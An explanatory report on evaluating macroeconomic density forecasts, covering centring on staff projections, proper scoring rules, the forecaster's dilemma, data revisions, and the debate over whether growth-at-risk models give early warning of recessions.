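The projection sets the centre, and the model determines the direction of the risk. The width also changes. Suppose the model's density is normal with a mean of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the staff forecast is 2 per cent. The closest symmetric curve centred on 2 per cent is normal, and its variance is the original variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the model's mean, 1² + 2² = 5. The standard deviation therefore rises from 1 point to about 2.2.

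| | Model's density | After centring on 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Chance of inflation above 4 per cent | 50% | 19% |
| Chance of inflation below 1 per cent | 0.1% | 33% |

The model implied that inflation would almost certainly be above the staff forecast. After the move, the risks look balanced, and inflation below 1 per cent looks quite likely. The move has turned a disagreement about the most likely outcome into uncertainty in both directions. Chahad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the densities before and after, because anyone who sees only the final chart cannot tell whether the density is wide because the outlook is uncertain or because the model and the staff disagree.

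They scored more than 1,500 models for headline inflation with and without the adjustment to check its effect on accuracy. Among the best models, centring on the staff forecast typically improved the score for the whole density by about 5 per cent one quarter ahead, and the score for the upper tail by about 10 per cent. It made little difference at longer horizons, except for a small gain in the whole-density score a year ahead. The staff's large errors in 2022 and 2023 probably explain part of the limited effect at longer horizons.

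### How the models did in 2020–22

In the final step, Chahad and colleagues chose eight models for headline inflation, six for core inflation and eight for growth. Each model had to beat a standard benchmark with changing volatility, and its skewness had to match the sign of the staff's forecast error at least 80 per cent of the time in the second half of the test period. They then averaged the quantiles of the chosen models, giving more weight to those with better scores.

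The combined densities were usually more accurate than the individual models they averaged. For the upper tail of inflation a year ahead, seven of the eight models had a larger penalty than the combined density, and the worst model's penalty was 2.5 times the combined density's. For the lower tail of growth at the same horizon, all eight models had penalties 5 to 70 per cent larger than the combined density's.

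The combined density for inflation in 2021 showed downside risks in March and June 2020, early in the pandemic. From the third quarter of 2020 it showed upside risks, and inflation turned out higher than the staff had projected. For 2022, it showed upside risks in every round from March 2021 until the staff raised their projection substantially in September 2022, when the risks became roughly balanced. Inflation in 2022 was also higher than the staff had projected in the rounds that showed upside risks.

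Over 2017–22, the skewness of the combined density correctly predicted the sign of the staff's error in headline inflation 60 to 75 per cent of the time. For growth, it was right 78 per cent of the time two years ahead, but only about 52 per cent of the time one and three years ahead, hardly better than chance.

Even the better figures overstate the models' skill, because the models were chosen partly for getting the sign right. Chahad and colleagues say that results without this condition would have been much weaker. A model that guessed the sign by tossing a fair coin would be right at least 16 times out of 20 about 0.6 per cent of the time, so about nine out of 1,500 such models would pass an 80 per cent test. The comparison is inexact, and the real models also had to meet accuracy conditions, but some of them may have passed by luck.

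The projections of December 2022 are a cleaner test, because the models had been chosen using outcomes only up to the third quarter of that year. In the paper's detailed results for that round, the combined density showed downside risks to headline inflation and upside risks to core inflation from the last quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2024. The paper's introduction reports persistent upside risks to headline inflation, which is true of the earlier rounds but not of this one.

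Both signals were right in every quarter, as headline inflation fell faster than the staff had projected and core inflation was higher than projected. All the outcomes lay within the central 68 per cent of the density. The models also showed downside risks to growth over the next five quarters, and growth was lower than projected, though only marginally in the middle of 2023.

That is a good result, especially because the two inflation signals pointed in opposite directions. But all six quarters come from one projection round, so they are closer to one success per variable than to six.

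### Are inflation's tail risks asymmetric?

Once the density is centred on the staff forecast, only its skewness shows whether the risks are mainly upwards or downwards, but economists disagree about whether inflation risks are asymmetric. Most studies of growth find that the lower tail moves more than the upper one. Chahad and colleagues see no such consensus for inflation, where the results depend on the predictors, the period and the country.

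*Inflation at Risk* found that American credit spreads had asymmetric effects on inflation, but European ones did not. In the ECB study, unemployment had a larger effect on the upper quantiles of euro area inflation than on the middle ones. *The ever changing challenges to price stability* (2023) concludes that inflation risk in the United States is asymmetric and varies considerably over time. It attributes the large upside risk of the 1960s and 1970s to a failure to offset shifts in that risk.

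The studies may disagree partly because the asymmetry varies over time. In the worked example for the United States, the 10 per cent quantile is 0.3 points below the median in the calm year and the 90 per cent quantile is 0.4 points above it. In the crisis year the gaps are 1.4 and 0.5 points. A sample of mostly calm years would look almost symmetric. A sample with both a financial crisis and an inflation surge could also look symmetric on average, even though the risks were lopsided in both episodes. It is therefore more useful to know which conditions lengthen which tail than whether inflation risk is asymmetric in general, but the data contain few financial crises or inflation surges.

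### The energy shock of 2026

The war in the Middle East and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz created another upside risk in 2026. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2026), published in June, showed it with scenarios rather than a density:

| | Inflation 2026 | Inflation 2027 | Inflation 2028 | Growth 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder scenario | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
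| Baseline | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Adverse scenario | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Severe scenario | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

In 2027 inflation is 3 percentage points above the baseline in the severe scenario and half a point below it in the milder one. The staff did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so this difference does not establish that the forecast distribution has a long upper tail, and the severe scenario's 5.3 per cent is not an estimate of inflation-at-risk.

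The energy prices in the scenarios are linked to probabilities because they are based on percentiles, according to *Outlook for the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), a lecture by a member of the ECB's Executive Board. A percentile for energy prices does not apply to inflation, however, because the severe scenario also assumes that wages and other prices respond more strongly. A 5 per cent chance of very expensive oil would mean a 5 per cent chance of the scenario's inflation only if this response were certain to follow.

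The earlier search for predictors suggests that models of this kind will not foresee an energy shock, but that labour market conditions can give some information about the upper tail of inflation. The ECB expected the shock to spread less to other prices than in 2021–24, partly because demand was weaker.

The early evidence favours those who saw upside risk. In March, investingLive's *ECB scenarios highlight a disasterous inflation scenario* (2026) reported that energy options implied probabilities heavily skewed towards higher prices. The staff's baseline for inflation in 2027 then rose from 2.0 per cent in March to 2.3 per cent in June and 2.5 per cent in September. Outside forecasters revised their forecasts less. In the ECB's (2026) third-quarter survey, they expected 2.2 per cent for 2027, up 0.1 percentage points from the previous round.

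## How can a density forecast be tested?

Testing a density forecast usually takes many forecasts, because economists see only one outcome for each and never the distribution it came from. If a forecaster predicts growth of 2 per cent and the outcome is −2, the error is 4 percentage points. But if the forecaster gave a contraction a 10 per cent chance, a contraction does not show that the forecast was wrong, since events given that chance should happen about one time in ten. A year of growth would not prove it right either. A single outcome can refute a density forecast only if the forecaster gave that outcome no chance at all.

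### Calibration and sharpness

A density forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, and sharp if it concentrates its probability tightly. A calibrated forecast can still be too vague to be useful, so Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Becker and colleagues point out that a forecast that puts all its probability on one number is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated.

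The opposite fault, being too vague, is harder to notice because the forecast's intervals can still contain the right share of outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution whose mean changed each time. One forecaster knew the current mean, while the other always gave the long-run distribution. Both forecasters' 90 per cent intervals contained about 90 per cent of the outcomes, but the first's were 3.29 units wide and the second's 4.65. Likewise, an economist who gives a 10 per cent chance of contraction every year may be well calibrated over a century but never warn that a contraction has become more likely.

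### Where the outcomes fall

To check the calibration of a whole density, economists record the position of each outcome in its forecast distribution. This position is called the probability integral transform, or PIT:

z = F(y)

For an outcome y, z = F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcomes no higher than y. If growth lands on the forecast's 5 per cent quantile, z is 0.05. When the forecasts are correct, z has a 5 per cent chance of being below 0.05, a 50 per cent chance of being below 0.5, and so on, so the values of z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds even if the forecast changes every year, because each outcome is compared with its own forecast. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, made this the basis of a general test.

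Suppose a forecaster gives forecast A from the first section, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, ten years in a row. Growth is 2.3, 1.3, 3.1, 0.2, 1.8, 2.7, 0.9, 3.5, 1.7 and 2.1 per cent. These outcomes fall at positions 0.62, 0.24, 0.86, 0.04, 0.42, 0.76, 0.14, 0.93, 0.38 and 0.54, with two in each fifth of the range. The table shows where the same ten outcomes would fall under three other forecasts.

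| Forecast | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Flat |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | U |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Hump |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Slope |

A U shape means that the forecasts were too narrow, so too many outcomes fell in the tails. A hump means that they were too wide. A slope means that they were biased, in this case towards predicting too much growth. But ten outcomes are far too few for a firm conclusion. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get the counts in the U-shaped row by chance, and only the sloped row would give some reason to doubt the forecaster's calibration.

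The positions should also be independent of one another if each forecast covers only the next period. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 observations with calm and volatile spells, and used the first half to estimate one fixed distribution for the second half. The positions were spread almost perfectly evenly overall, but they bunched at both ends during volatile spells and in the middle during calm ones. As a result, their squared distances from the average were correlated over time. Bands of constant width around a growth forecast could have the same fault, and counting the outcomes inside them would not reveal it.

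Forecasts can be wrong even when the positions are evenly spread. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill in which three forecasters take turns at random. One forecaster's densities are always too high, another's too low and the third's too wide. These errors offset each other almost exactly, so the combined positions look even.

### Scores that reward honesty

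A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, so economists can compare forecasters by their average scores. The simplest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for events that either happen or don't. A forecaster who gives a contraction a probability of q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster really believes that the probability is 10 per cent. The expected penalty is

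0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.1)²

The expected penalty is smallest when q is 0.1, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The plain distance, 1 − q if the event happens and q if it does not, is not a proper score. Its expected value is 0.1 + 0.8q, which is smallest at q = 0, so a forecaster who sees a 10 per cent risk would do best to report a risk of zero.

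Three proper scores are common for growth and inflation. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome:

Log score = log f(y)

Higher is better, although some authors reverse the sign to make it a penalty. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a penalty that adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold x:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

Here 1(y ≤ x) is 1 if the outcome is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. For growth, the CRPS is in percentage points, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error. The pinball loss, which quantile regression minimises, can also score a single forecast quantile.

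The table shows these scores for forecasts A and B from the first section. Both have a mean of 2 per cent, but B includes a 10 per cent chance of a bad year, with growth around −1.6 per cent.

| | A, if growth is 2 | B, if growth is 2 | A, if growth is −2 | B, if growth is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the mean | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.92 | −0.93 | −8.92 | −3.12 |
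| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.44 | 3.30 |
| Pinball loss, 5 per cent quantile (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.24 | 0.38 |

The means of A and B have the same errors in both years, so a test of point forecasts cannot distinguish them. Their log scores are almost identical when growth is 2 per cent, but B's is 5.8 points better in the recession. It would take about 800 years of 2 per cent growth for A to make up that difference, so the result of comparing log scores depends almost entirely on the rare recession.

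When growth is −2 per cent, the CRPS favours B over A by much less than the log score does. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, which is about 330 times as high under B as under A. The CRPS also depends on distance, and most of B's probability is still about 4 points away from the outcome. If growth were 2 per cent for nine years and −2 per cent for one, B would have the better average log score (−1.15 against −1.72), but A would have the better average CRPS (0.55 against 0.58).

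The two scores can disagree without either being faulty. If B were the true distribution, it would score better on both in the long run. But forecasts are rarely exactly true, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Diebold and colleagues proved that no ranking of two wrong densities can suit every user, whereas the correct density is best for all of them. A finance ministry that plans on the 5 per cent quantile should therefore give more weight to the pinball loss at that quantile than a central bank that needs only the mean should.

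### Few recessions, little power

The usual way to check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. The economist takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores in each of n periods and calculates

t = √n × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

If t is above about 2 or below about −2, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the forecasts overlap, the standard deviation must be larger to allow for correlation.

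If B is the true distribution, about 95 per cent of its advantage over A in the log score comes from the bad years. From ordinary years alone, it would typically take more than a thousand years of data to tell the two forecasts apart. There is a 12 per cent chance that twenty years will pass without a bad one, and an economist would then learn almost nothing about which forecast was better.

Counting how often growth falls below its predicted 5 per cent quantile is not much more powerful. Suppose growth has a 10 per cent chance of falling below it, so the forecaster has understated the risk by half. Over 40 independent years, a test at the 5 per cent significance level would reject the forecasts only if growth fell below the quantile at least five times. The test would therefore detect the error only 37 per cent of the time. With about 150 years of data, it would detect the error roughly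 three-quarters of the time.

A test can even rank the worse forecast higher. In any year when growth is above about 0.4 per cent, A's pinball loss at the 5 per cent quantile is 0.1 points lower than B's, because B's low quantile is further below the outcome. Even if B is true, growth has a one-in-three chance of staying above 0.4 per cent for ten years. The gap would then be the same every year, so A's lead would appear certain in the test.

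Lukas Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, found the same problem in simulations of daily financial returns. With up to two years of data, tests at the 1 and 2.5 per cent quantiles had little power against models that understated risk, and those models sometimes came out as significantly better. Two years of trading provide about 500 observations, as many as 125 years of quarterly GDP.

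Making four-quarter forecasts every quarter worsens the shortage of data, because the forecast periods overlap. If quarterly surprises are independent, 80 overlapping outcomes provide only roughly as much information about average growth as 20 separate ones. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the PIT positions into four series, the first with positions 1, 5, 9 and so on, and testing each separately. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, each test uses the 1.25 per cent level. Splitting the data loses little when there are thousands of daily returns, but here it leaves only 20 positions in each series.

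Expected shortfall is harder still to test, because no proper score exists for it alone. An economist has to score it together with the quantile that defines the tail. One check replaces every outcome above the 5 per cent quantile q with q, and every outcome y below it with q − (q − y)/0.05. If the forecasts are right, these values should average to the expected shortfall. Under forecast A, an ordinary year counts as 0.4 and a year with growth of −2 per cent as about −47. One such year in twenty would lower the average from 0.4 to −2.0, which is below A's expected shortfall of −0.1.

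Tests can also reject good forecasts. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026) show in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* that when a model has many predictors, errors in estimating its coefficients can make an ordinary test of expected shortfall reject far too often. When they corrected for this in forecasts of Canadian growth, the test dropped some of its earlier rejections and produced some new ones.

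### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on how they did before recessions is a mistake, even though recessions carry most of the information. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why, using 10,000 simulated outcomes to compare three forecasters. The first made the best possible use of the available information, the second always gave the long-run distribution, and the third, an "extremist", had the same information as the first but always predicted 2.5 units too high.

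| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5 per cent only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall but looked best when only extreme outcomes counted. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because honest forecasters will look bad after every disaster and can avoid that only by exaggerating. In the Brier example, a forecaster judged only after contractions faces only the penalty (1 − q)², so the best strategy is to predict a contraction with certainty every year, whatever the forecaster believes. The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as recessions are.

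Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of US GDP growth from 1985 to 2011. They compared a simple model, which predicted growth from past growth, with a version whose coefficients and shock sizes could change over time. Over all quarters, the flexible model had a better CRPS four quarters ahead (0.33) than the simple model (0.36). In the weakest tenth of quarters, the simple model seemed better, with 0.87 against 0.97. The results for inflation were absurd, because when judged only on quarters of high inflation, all four models they tested seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

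Comparing the New York Fed's density for 2008 with the Survey of Professional Forecasters' density has the same weakness, since people study that year only because of what happened in it. A fair test would also include the years when the New York Fed's staff saw large risks but no recession came.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that sorting forecasts by their outcomes is enough to cause the bias. After an extreme event, even well-calibrated forecasts will seem too moderate. Sorting by the forecast avoids this. For example, an economist can take all the quarters in which a model put the chance of contraction above 30 per cent and count how many contractions followed.

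### Weighted scores

An economist who cares mostly about recessions can keep all the years but give more weight to part of the distribution. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by adding a weight w(x) for each threshold:

Weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx

If w(x) is 1 below zero and 0 above it, the score measures only how well the forecaster predicted whether growth would fall below zero, −1 per cent, −2 per cent and so on. The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so years of positive growth still count. A forecaster who predicts a slump every year gets a worse score whenever growth is good, and the score remains proper.

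In the earlier example of ten years, with growth of 2 per cent in nine and −2 per cent in one, A had the better ordinary CRPS. With this weight, B has the better average, at 0.18 against 0.20, because the weighted score doesn't measure how well each forecast described ordinary growth. In the American data, the flexible model again did better, with a weighted score of 0.062 against 0.068 for forecasts four quarters ahead.

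Weighting makes the score more relevant to the question, but the data still contain few recessions. In the American data, the differences between models were generally less significant with weights than without. Lerch and colleagues explain this with a theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. When one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test uses the ratio of their densities at every outcome. This amounts to comparing unweighted log scores, so ignoring part of the distribution discards evidence.

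A weighted score can also mislead when the sample contains no extreme outcomes, because the forecaster who gave them the lowest probability then always scores best. In a simulation with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, moving the threshold further into the tail made the tests more likely to favour a forecast whose tail was too thin. Economists should therefore report both weighted and unweighted scores and choose a threshold that growth has crossed several times.

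No proper score can show whether a forecast's far tail is right. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, for any distribution, there is another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes to that of the first. Average scores might therefore show that a model gives reasonable probabilities of a mild contraction, but they cannot show that its probability of a depression is right.

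### Testing with revised data

An out-of-sample test should use only what a forecaster could have known at the time, but many tests use today's version of past data. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone tested the growth-at-risk method in *Vulnerable Growth* by re-estimating it every quarter from 1993 on, always with data that ended before the forecast period. However, they used final revised GDP figures, and they had original versions of the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index only for recent years.

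Data revisions can make a model look better than it would have been at the time. For example, they raised the annual rate of decline in GDP in the last quarter of 2008 from 3.8 to 8.5 per cent. If a model's 5 per cent quantile falls by 0.3 points for each point that current growth is lower, a test with revised data would put growth-at-risk 1.4 points lower, a stronger warning than a forecaster could have given with the data available in early 2009.

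The financial index raises a subtler problem, because the Chicago Fed measures each component relative to that component's average and standard deviation over the whole sample, and estimates the weights from past data. The current value of the index for 2006 therefore reflects later data from the crisis, which affect how much each market counts and how large a move is considered unusual. Economists who choose the index because it did well in 2008 give the forecast a further advantage in the test, which no correction to the data can remove.

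Lerch and colleagues avoided part of the problem by estimating each forecast from the GDP and price figures available in the quarter it was made, and comparing it with the second published estimate of the outcome rather than the latest one. Revisions don't always make a model look more accurate, since a later figure for the outcome may be further from the forecast than the first one. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone did not measure the net effect of revisions on their own results, so their test shows how the method would have done with better data than any forecaster had at the time.

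## Do growth-at-risk models warn of recessions in time?

A growth-at-risk model can be well calibrated and still warn of recessions too late. If its 5 per cent quantile falls only once output is already shrinking, policymakers learn little beyond what the latest employment figures show. The American recession of 2007–09 is the natural test case because it began in the financial system. It started in December 2007, nine months before Lehman Brothers failed, so a timely warning would have had to come during 2007.

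The early evidence that growth-at-risk models warn of recessions in time comes from the out-of-sample test in *Vulnerable Growth*, which covers forecasts from 1993 to 2015. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone found that the quantiles were almost identical to those estimated from the full sample, even though the estimates made before 2008 could not use data from the financial crisis. The data from earlier recessions must therefore already have shown the link between tight credit and a long lower tail.

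They compared these forecasts with those of a model that used only current growth. The model with financial conditions often scored better and rarely scored worse. Its calibration was good in the lower tail but poor in the middle of the distribution. The model without financial conditions was also well calibrated in the lower tail, so that result is not evidence for including them. The test also used revised data and covered only two recessions, those of 2001 and 2007–09.

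Current growth alone is an easy benchmark to beat because it leaves out business surveys, employment, housing permits and the other indicators economists watch. A financial index might improve on it only because markets react to the same news that those indicators reflect.

### The Brookings critique

In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues tested that possibility. They condensed 112 American series into two indices. The global factor captures what all the series have in common, and the financial factor captures what the financial series still have in common after accounting for the global factor. One model used only current growth, another added the global factor, and the third added both factors. Starting with data from 1975 to early 1984, they forecast growth one and four quarters ahead until 2019.

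Adding the financial factor barely changed the forecast scores one quarter ahead. Four quarters ahead it improved them very slightly, and only in some periods. None of the models gave much probability to a downturn at the start of 2008. The distributions from both models with a global factor widened only when financial stress jumped in the last quarter of 2008, almost a year into the recession. In December 2007, the New York Fed's staff, relying on judgement and scenarios, had put the chance of falling output between 15 and 25 per cent.

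A second test, from 2005 to 2019, used only the figures available on each date to forecast growth in the current quarter and the next. Each month's market data were available on the first day of the following month, while employment figures took about 5 days, industrial production 16 and consumer spending 30. Having market data earlier helped the forecasts very little, partly because surveys of purchasing managers also come out on the first day.

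Plagborg-Møller and colleagues also tested how precisely the shape of the distribution can be estimated. They fitted a skewed t-distribution whose location, scale and shape depended on current growth and the two factors, and calculated a range of plausible values for each estimate. They estimated the mean fairly precisely, but the ranges for the standard deviation, skewness and fatness of the tails were very wide. Giovanni Ricco, one of the four economists, noted that a flat line would fit inside the range for the standard deviation.

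The estimated probability of a recession still varied a great deal, but nearly all of the variation came from changes in the mean. Suppose growth is normally distributed with a constant standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the mean falls from 2.5 per cent to zero, the chance of a contraction rises from 11 to 50 per cent. A much simpler model of the mean would therefore give almost the same recession probabilities.

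Data from other countries did not settle the matter. The United States has had only two banking crises since 1980, so Plagborg-Møller and colleagues collected data on 13 advanced economies, which had 99 country-years of banking crisis between them. They searched up to 34 indicators per country for any that predicted the mean, volatility or skewness of growth in the next quarter. Share prices helped predict the mean in 7 of the 13 countries, by a lenient standard. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helped predict volatility, also in 7. No indicator had a sizeable effect on skewness in more than a few countries. This part of the study measured fit within the sample, and the international data lacked corporate bond spreads, the indicator with perhaps the best record in American research.

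In an interview for *When is growth at risk?* (2020), a Brookings research summary, Lucrezia Reichlin said that investors price the risk of a recession "only once they see it". She called recessions fundamentally unforecastable, but still wanted regulators to limit financial fragility because it probably makes recessions worse.

### Was the comparison fair to financial data?

Mark Gertler, one of two economists whose comments were printed with the paper, accepted the result but stressed how narrow the question was. In most theories of financial crises, falling output weakens banks and borrowers, and their weakness lowers output further, all at about the same time. The global factor captures that interaction, so the paper tests only whether financial data give a separate early signal, not how much finance matters to the economy.

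Gertler also pointed out that successful policy can make an indicator look less reliable. In March 2020 the gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and government bonds rose from 2 percentage points to almost 4.25. The Federal Reserve then promised to buy corporate bonds, and corporate spreads fell by about a point. If the Fed prevents a slump in this way, a later test of whether wide spreads predict slumps will count the wide spread as a false alarm.

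Nellie Liang, a co-author of the 11-country study of growth-at-risk, thought the financial factor was biased against finding any value in financial data. She instead used two Chicago Fed indices, the NFCI and an index of real activity that contains no financial series. She removed from the NFCI everything that the activity index could explain, and found that the remainder still lowered the 5 per cent quantile of next-quarter growth significantly more than it lowered the median. Her objection to the way the factors were built is fair, but her result is in-sample, and few of her observations came from periods of tight credit.

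The real-time test partly addresses Liang's point, because one of its models used a factor built only from non-financial series. Adding financial series to that factor improved the score very slightly, so the lack of a gain in that test can't be due only to the global factor already reflecting financial news.

In 2021, Patrick Adams, Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone built distributions around consensus forecasts for growth, unemployment and inflation, and the New York Fed's *Outlook-at-Risk* extends this work, as Adrian, Luciani and colleagues describe. Professional forecasters have already seen the surveys and employment figures, so if financial stress predicts their forecast errors, it must contain something they did not use. That could be information about the tail, or forecasters might be slow to react to markets.

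The New York Fed's published readings are weak evidence that growth-at-risk models warn of recessions early. The reading for November 2008 was very low, but the recession had started eleven months earlier. The reading for November 2019, just before the pandemic, was close to zero.

A more recent test supports the original claim at the one-year horizon. *Reading the Room with AI* used a benchmark with current growth and 123 monthly series, 38 of them on money, credit, interest rates and market prices. It forecast average growth over four quarters for 70 periods, the first ending in late 2008 and the last in early 2026. The table shows how much adding one more indicator to the benchmark reduced the pinball loss. A negative number means the forecasts got worse.

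| Indicator added | 5 to 25 per cent quantiles | 30 to 70 per cent | 75 to 95 per cent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCI | 16.1% | −3.9% | −2.7% | 0.7% |
| Expected share price volatility | 4.0% | −1.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Disagreement between forecasters | −1.8% | −0.1% | 1.5% | −0.1% |
| Oil price | −18.3% | 0.1% | 13.2% | −0.8% |

Adding the NFCI improved the forecasts of the low quantiles considerably, even though the benchmark already contained financial data. It made the forecasts of the rest of the distribution slightly worse, so the gain for the whole distribution was under 1 per cent. This may explain part of the disagreement, because the Brookings study compared scores for the whole density, in which worse central quantiles can offset better low ones.

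Seventy overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as twenty independent ones, and the test period starts with the worst financial crisis in decades. Much of the 16 per cent could therefore come from 2008. A separate problem is that the main results rely on today's version of the NFCI.

### Hindsight in the financial index

The Chicago Fed revises the whole history of the NFCI as new data arrive. One reason is that it measures each component against an average that includes later years, as described in the previous section. Another reason is that it estimates the index with a smoothing filter, which can bring later information into earlier values, as Adrian, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine-learning Growth at Risk*.

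Smoothing a stress index with later data can create a warning that was not available at the time. Suppose the true stress readings for four quarters are 0, 0, 3 and 3, and each smoothed value is the average of that quarter and its two neighbours. A forecaster in the second quarter would have seen only the two zeros, but the smoothed value for that quarter is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. If each point of stress lowers the 5 per cent quantile of growth by 2 percentage points, a test with the smoothed data shows growth-at-risk falling by 2 percentage points one quarter before the stress began.

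Adrian, Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aaron Amburgey and Michael McCracken, who reconstructed the NFCI as it would have looked on each past date. These real-time versions still helped to predict the quantiles of growth and were useful in the run-up to recessions. Hindsight in the data therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

Choosing the NFCI still involves hindsight, because economists at the Chicago Fed described the method behind it only in 2012. The Brookings real-time test has less of this problem because it re-estimated its factors from a broad set of series at each date.

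### Do the densities need to be skewed?

A falling lower quantile and a steady upper one look like growing skewness, but a symmetric distribution can produce the same pattern. Let x measure how tight credit is. Suppose that growth is normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 − x and a standard deviation of 1.5 + 0.6x. The outer quantiles are then

5 per cent quantile = (2.5 − x) − 1.645 × (1.5 + 0.6x) = 0.03 − 1.99x

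95 per cent quantile = (2.5 − x) + 1.645 × (1.5 + 0.6x) = 4.97 − 0.01x

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 per cent quantile | 0.0 | −2.0 | −3.9 |
| 95 per cent quantile | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 per cent | −0.6 | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Chance of contraction | 5% | 24% | 43% |

Each point of tightness lowers the mean by 1 point and moves both quantiles about 1 point further from it, so the lower quantile falls by about 2 points and the upper one hardly changes. None of these distributions is skewed, but growth over a period with many calm years and a few tight ones would have a long lower tail.

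If the mean had changed but the standard deviation had stayed at 1.5, the 95 per cent quantile would have fallen from 5.0 to 3.0. A stable upper tail is therefore evidence that the spread changes with credit conditions, but only if economists can estimate that tail precisely, and the wide ranges in the Brookings study suggest that they often can't.

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone also tried a simpler normal model, and its out-of-sample scores were only slightly lower than the quantile method's. Skewness also matters little in the invented tight-credit example from an earlier section, where the skewed curve had outer quantiles of −3.9 and 4.3 per cent. A normal curve with the same two quantiles has an expected shortfall of −4.9 instead of −5.0 per cent, and a 47 per cent chance of contraction instead of 44. A more lopsided curve would differ more from the normal, especially in the far tail,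 but for a recession alarm the first priority is to get the mean and the spread right.

This conclusion makes older models worth considering, such as vector autoregressions, which predict several variables from the recent values of all of them. Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino used versions in which the size of the shocks changes over time. Although the shocks in their basic version were symmetric, the lower tail of growth moved more than the upper one because volatility tended to rise when expected growth fell. The tail forecasts were about as accurate as those from quantile regression. Liang cites a later study by the same three economists in which financial variables improved estimates of tail risk for the current quarter.

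GARCH models, which are standard in finance, need even less information. They update the variance of growth after each surprise, for example by this rule:

Next variance = 0.2 + 0.3 × (latest surprise)² + 0.6 × current variance

With a variance of 2, the 5 per cent quantile lies 2.3 points below the mean. If growth is then 4 points lower than expected, the next variance is 0.2 + 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.2, and the quantile lies 4.1 points below the mean. Christian Brownlees and André Souza compared GARCH models with quantile regressions on financial indicators in 24 OECD countries. Out of sample, the GARCH models were about as accurate as the regressions, and perhaps slightly more accurate.

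That result weakens the case for using growth-at-risk models as an early warning. In a GARCH model the spread widens only after a surprise, so it cannot signal the first bad quarter. If it scores as well as a regression on financial conditions, the regression either warns no earlier or raises enough false alarms to cancel the benefit of its earlier warnings. However, when Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone added GARCH terms to their normal model for the United States, the terms contributed nothing because growth and financial conditions already explained the changes in volatility.

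Regime-switching models, which James Hamilton introduced in 1989, assume that the economy moves between two states, such as expansion and recession. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone suggest letting financial conditions change the probability of moving from one state to the other. In forecast B from the first section, the 5 per cent quantile is 0.9 per cent if the chance of a bad year is 2 per cent, about zero if it is 5 per cent, and −1.6 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The 95 per cent quantile stays at about 3.7 per cent. In such an economy, growth-at-risk would be very sensitive to small errors in the estimated chance of a recession, so it would be better to publish that chance instead.

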